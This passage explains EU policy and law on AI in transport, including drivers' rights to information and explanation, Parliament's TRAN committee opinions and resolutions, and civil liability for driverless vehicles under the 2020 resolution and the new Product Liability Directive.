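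The driver has stronger rights today, spread over several laws:

- **Information:** Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Platforms may argue that self-employed drivers aren't their workers, but a separate duty in the same article covers anyone about whom an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions.
- **Explanation:** Article 86 entitles people to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, if they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The suspension would probably qualify, whereas one lost job might not.
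- **Objection:** The AI Act has no general right to object. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and, where it allows them under a contract or with consent, lets people contest them and ask for human intervention.
- **Human decision:** The 2024 directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend a worker's account, and gives workers a right to ask for a review. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

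The platform work directive comes closest to what TRAN wanted, because it also covers decisions that software merely supports. But it doesn't protect bus drivers whose work is scheduled with software, a group that TRAN members had deliberately included. Those drivers must rely on the GDPR, and on the AI Act once its postponed high-risk rules apply.

### Skills

Recital 5a calls for "education, upskilling and reskilling of workers" as part of measures to remove barriers to digitalisation, with particular attention to less digitally developed regions. A train driver, for example, could learn to supervise an automated train (upskilling) or prepare for a different job if drivers were no longer needed (reskilling). The committee kept this passage from Cutajar's draft.

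The call for retraining is in a recital, so it creates no duty. TRAN did not say who would provide the training or how it would be funded. None of its amendments to the articles deals with retraining, so the opinion gives workers whose jobs disappear no entitlement they could claim. One legal reason for caution is that the EU treaties don't allow the EU to harmonise national laws on vocational training.

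The closest rule in the final Act is Article 4, on AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. The Act defines the term much as Cutajar proposed in the industry committee, though that amendment may not have been the source. TRAN's opinion doesn't use the term.

Article 4 first required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The 2026 amendment requires only measures to "support the development" of that literacy. In recital 8, the European Union says it made the change because the original requirement burdened companies, particularly small ones, and asks the Commission and member states to help with training and information. A bus company may now find it easier to comply by offering a course without checking whether its drivers learned enough.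 Both versions cover only people who work with AI, so neither helps a driver whom AI has replaced.

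## Liability and the plenary resolutions of 2019 to 2021

Rules on human oversight and data are meant to prevent accidents, while liability law determines who pays after one. The AI Act has no rules on compensation, and Cutajar's March 2022 draft opinion proposed none. Parliament dealt with compensation in other files, mainly in its resolution of 20 October 2020, where it asked the Commission to propose a law making operators of high-risk AI pay for the harm it causes even if they were not at fault.

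TRAN contributed to that resolution and to several others on AI and automation. The plenary voted on each of these non-binding texts, but never on the Cutajar opinion.

### The resolutions TRAN worked on

| Date | Subject | TRAN rapporteur | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2019 | Autonomous driving | Wim van de Camp (European People's Party, EPP) | 585 | 85 | 26 |
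| 20 October 2020 | Civil liability for AI | Cláudia Monteiro de Aguiar (EPP) | 626 | 25 | 40 |
| 20 October 2020 | AI ethics | Valter Flego (Renew) | 559 | 44 | 88 |
| 20 October 2020 | Intellectual property and AI | Andor Deli (EPP) | 612 | 66 | 12 |
| 20 January 2021 | AI and international law | Ondřej Kovařík (Renew) | 364 | 274 | 52 |

**Autonomous driving** is the only file in the table that TRAN led, and the resulting resolution is the closest thing to a TRAN report on AI in transport. It dates from the previous parliamentary term, before Cutajar became a member, and covers every mode of transport despite its title. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Autonomous driving in European transport* (2019), members wanted detailed rules for drones, common definitions of automation levels for ships and further work towards fully automated trains.

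The committee's text, the European Parliament's *Report on autonomous driving in European transport* (2018), describes the EU's product liability and motor insurance laws as unprepared for autonomous vehicles. It asks the Commission to examine whether liability should shift to manufacturers, and whether extra duties for owners and drivers could compensate for such a shift. Agence Europe's *Autonomous cars; European Parliament proposes initial approach to liability issues* overstated the text's position by reporting that it favoured manufacturer liability.

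The report also calls for compulsory event data recorders, partly to establish who was responsible for a crash. The EU has since required them in new cars, but national authorities may obtain the data only for accident research and analysis.

TRAN had more influence on **AI ethics**, because it had the stronger status of an associated committee. The six transport paragraphs in the report that the European Parliament (2020) put to the vote largely repeat Flego's opinion. They call for modern infrastructure and for EU-wide standards for trustworthy AI in all modes of transport. They also argue that autonomous vehicles will not eliminate accidents, which makes it more important that the vehicles' decisions can be explained. TRAN had wanted AI decisions always to be explainable to users in non-technical terms, but the report concedes elsewhere that this isn't always possible.

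Those six paragraphs omit one of TRAN's better ideas, a request that the Commission explore how existing transport supervisors could act against AI that violates fundamental rights. This would have partly met the main objection to sectoral priority. The wider resolution's more lasting theme was members' call for mandatory assessment of high-risk AI, as the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020) summarises it. The Commission took up this approach in the AI Act six months later.

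**Intellectual property** had the least to do with transport. Wording from the drafting stage of TRAN's opinion, available on Parltrack, describes fragmented rights as an obstacle to developing AI for transport. Parltrack's *3 Amendments of Josianne CUTAJAR related to 2020/2015(INI)* shows that her amendments mostly added references to tourism. The European Parliament's official summary, *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2020), mentions no specific transport measures.

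The resolution on **international law** returned to the question of liability. Cutajar negotiated on it for S&D in TRAN. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence* (2021), members expected autonomous vehicles to cause many cross-border disputes and wanted specific EU rules on which country's law applies. At present, a Spanish court and a German court could apply different laws to the same crash, because Spain is party to a 1971 convention on traffic accidents and Germany is not. It is hard to judge support for this idea from the close vote, since most of the resolution concerns military AI and the use of AI by the state.

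Parliament adopted another resolution, on AI for consumers, in May 2021. Kosma Złotowski wrote TRAN's opinion, and Cutajar again negotiated for S&D. Cutajar gave the speech on human-centric AI during the debate on this resolution.

### TRAN's opinion on civil liability

TRAN adopted its liability opinion on 14 July 2020 by 49 votes to none. Monteiro de Aguiar, a Portuguese member, was the rapporteur, and Parltrack lists Cutajar as the S&D negotiator.

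The committee argued that responsibility should move away from the driver as a vehicle becomes more automated. The Spanish version of its opinion, the European Parliament's *Opinión de la Comisión de Transportes y Turismo* (2020), places full liability on the manufacturer and the operator at the end of this shift. The committee also argued that a driver who has used an automated system lawfully should not be liable, and that victims should receive compensation quickly, without waiting for companies to settle who is to blame.

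TRAN wanted producers of AI to be liable unless they could show otherwise. If they could, the burden of proof would pass to the operator, provided the operator had more control than the vehicle's owner or user.

The committee presented the first half of this as existing law, which was wrong with respect to compensation. Under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, a producer was liable without fault, but the injured person first had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Proving the defect could be the hardest part of a case involving a car that makes decisions with a neural network, so the committee was asking for a larger change than it seems to have realised.

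The mistake also appears in one of Cutajar's 15 amendments, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Josianne CUTAJAR related to 2020/2014(INL)*. Comparing them with the adopted text gives a fair idea of what Cutajar wanted and how far the committee agreed:

| Cutajar's amendments (May 2020) | Adopted opinion (July 2020) |
|---|---|
| Producers of AI carry the burden of proof | Included, with operators next in line |
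| An EU liability mechanism specifically for AI in transport | A general EU liability framework |
| Mandatory requirements for AI in high-risk transport sectors | Requirements for high-risk applications, but no labelling of transport as high-risk in advance |
| Technology that traces decisions about a product's development to a natural person | Recorders that help to identify a responsible person or company after a serious accident |
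| A compensation fund paid for by manufacturers | Not included |

The committee accepted the general principles but left out or softened the proposals that would have cost manufacturers most. Where its wording resembles Cutajar's amendment, the amendment may not have been the source, since other members proposed some of the same things.

The fund would have been the most useful of these to victims who could not identify the responsible company, or who found that it had gone bankrupt. It would have mattered less on the roads, where EU law already requires national bodies to compensate people hit by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. Someone hit by a delivery drone may have no such body to turn to.

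### What Parliament asked for in October 2020

Unlike TRAN, the European Parliament's plenary left producers' liability mainly to the Product Liability Directive and concentrated on operators. Its resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), includes a complete draft regulation for the Commission to use.

The draft distinguishes two kinds of operator. A "frontend" operator has some control over the risk and benefits from using the system, like a company that runs a fleet of driverless taxis. A "backend" operator continuously defines the system's features and supplies data and essential support, like a company that maintains the driving software. What they owe depends on the system:

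- **High-risk systems:** Operators face strict liability. They must pay even if they took every precaution, unless the cause was force majeure, such as an extraordinary natural disaster. They must also have liability insurance.
- **Other systems:** Operators are liable only if they were at fault, but the law presumes that they were. They can rebut this by showing, for instance, that they chose a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed all available updates.

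For high-risk systems, compensation is capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or serious immaterial harm that causes economic loss. Injured people have 30 years to bring a claim.

Here, unlike in the AI Act, "high-risk" refers to autonomous systems with a significant potential to cause harm at random, beyond what people can reasonably expect. An annex was supposed to list them all. The first draft, by Axel Voss, the German EPP member in charge of the file, listed highly and fully automated vehicles, drones and autonomous traffic management. The annex to the adopted resolution is blank, so Parliament never said whether a driverless car was high-risk.

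### A driverless taxi hits a cyclist

Suppose a driverless taxi hits a cyclist at night. A taxi firm owns the car and decides when to send it out, while a separate company updates the driving software every week. The cyclist's medical costs and lost earnings come to €1.2 million. If driverless taxis were on the high-risk list, the claim would go like this:

1. The cyclist can claim the whole sum from either company. It is enough to show that the taxi's operation caused the injury, and neither company can argue that the system acted on its own. (If the software company counts as a producer under the Product Liability Directive, the claim against it falls under that directive instead.)
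2. If the cyclist had no lights, the court can reduce the sum. A reduction of a quarter would leave €900,000. Both sides may use the taxi's data as evidence.
3. The taxi firm's insurer pays.
4. Once the cyclist has the full amount, the taxi firm or its insurer can recover part of it from the software company, according to how much control each had. If the software company had 60% of the control, it would owe €540,000.

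If driverless taxis were not on the list, the taxi firm could avoid liability under the draft regulation by proving that it had been careful. But stricter national laws would still apply, and many countries have such laws for road traffic.

The EU's Motor Insurance Directive requires vehicles to be insured but leaves each country to decide when someone is liable. In Germany, the keeper of a car is already strictly liable, so the cyclist could claim from the taxi firm without any new EU law. In Ireland, a victim generally has to prove negligence, so the resolution would have changed much more there.

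To avoid duplication, existing compulsory insurance would count towards the new duty if it covered the same amounts, but it might not always do so. The EU minimum for injuries, as revised in 2021, is either €6.45 million per accident or €1.3 million per injured person, depending on the country. A policy with the €1.3 million minimum would cover this cyclist but not a victim with losses of €2 million, so the taxi firm would need extra cover.

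The cap is a more serious problem when there are several victims, because they have to share it. If the taxi hit three people with losses of €1.5 million each, they would get about €667,000 each. German law allows up to €10 million in total for injuries when a car is driving itself, twice the limit for ordinary cars. The draft regulation would have prevailed over national law where the two classified a system differently for strict liability, but it is unclear whether that would have displaced the German limit. If it had, victims of a driverless taxi could have received less than victims of an ordinary one unless they also had a claim against the manufacturer, despite Parliament's principle that both should have the same protection.

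### The case for and against strict liability

Parliament's main argument for strict liability was that victims may be unable to prove fault. A cyclist hit by a self-driving taxi can't inspect its software, and even the developer may be unable to say why it failed to brake. Several companies may have supplied code, maps and sensor data, and each can blame the others. Under fault-based rules, the victim could lose because nobody can reconstruct what happened. Strict liability removes the need to find a mistake and places the cost on a company that chose to run the risk and profits from it. It also gives operators a reason to prevent accidents that no court would have blamed them for.

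The argument is less persuasive when the operator is a private individual. The owner of a self-driving car may do little more than enter a destination, yet would be a frontend operator under Parliament's definition. In theory, the owner's insurer can recover the money from the manufacturer, but under the 1985 directive it must prove a defect to do so. The problem of proof therefore moves from the victim to the insurer, which is better equipped to handle it because it has engineers and lawyers.

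Another objection is that strict liability for AI could slow the adoption of safer vehicles. In a country where human drivers pay only when they are at fault, a taxi firm that replaced its drivers with software would become liable for more accidents, even if it had fewer. This distortion comes from treating human drivers and software differently, and making liability strict for all vehicles, as Germany does, would remove it.

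In its liability opinion, TRAN said that human error plays a part in up to 90% of road accidents. In its ethics opinion, adopted the same day, it gave a figure of about 95%. Neither figure is an estimate of how many accidents automation would prevent, because software also makes errors.

Insurance worried Parliament most. Insurers set premiums using past claims, and there were few claims involving autonomous systems. Members feared that high premiums would hold back research and small companies, which helps explain the caps. They rejected a taxpayer-funded EU compensation fund but suggested that countries could set up temporary funds for exceptional cases. The problem seems manageable for road vehicles, because motor insurers already cover large numbers of cars and can adjust their prices as claims come in. It is more serious for new products such as delivery robots.

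Strict liability also leaves victims to prove causation. That is easy when a taxi hits a cyclist. But if two cars collide after software mistimes a city's traffic signals, a victim may struggle to show that the timing caused the crash.

### The AI Liability Directive and the new Product Liability Directive

On 28 September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive instead of the law Parliament had asked for, accompanied by an *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) of the same date. A Portuguese legal study, *Analysis of the Resolution of the European Parliament from October 20th 2020*, contrasts the two approaches and describes Parliament's as a way of spreading risk across society through insurance and a guarantee fund.

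The Commission's proposal kept fault-based liability but tried to make fault easier to prove. Courts could order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim showed that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could in some circumstances presume that the breach had led to the AI's harmful output. The cyclist would still have had to show a breach, such as a taxi firm ignoring a warning about its sensors. The Commission left strict liability and compulsory insurance to a later review.

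That review will not take place. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee an agreement, and did so later that year. Voss, who also led Parliament's work on this proposal, opposed the withdrawal.

The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, did become law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It is closer to TRAN's 2020 opinion than to the plenary resolution, because it makes producers pay rather than operators. Several of its changes would help the cyclist:

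- Software, including AI, counts as a product, so the company that develops the driving system can be liable in its own right.
- Manufacturers remain responsible for defects that arise after sale through updates they control, or through their failure to supply safety updates.
- Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if it refuses.
- If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.
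- There is no cap on compensation.

TRAN wanted to put the burden of proof on producers, but this has happened only in part. The victim still carries it at first, and manufacturers can rebut the presumptions. In most countries, they can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Companies are likely to try this defence often when AI behaves unexpectedly.

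The directive also does not help the cyclist if the taxi had no defect. A car can be as safe as the public is entitled to expect and still hit someone. The claim then depends on national traffic law, as it did before 2020, and the outcome may differ between Germany and Ireland. Even if there is a defect, the new rules apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Victims of older driverless cars will have to rely on the 1985 rules for as long as those cars are on the road.
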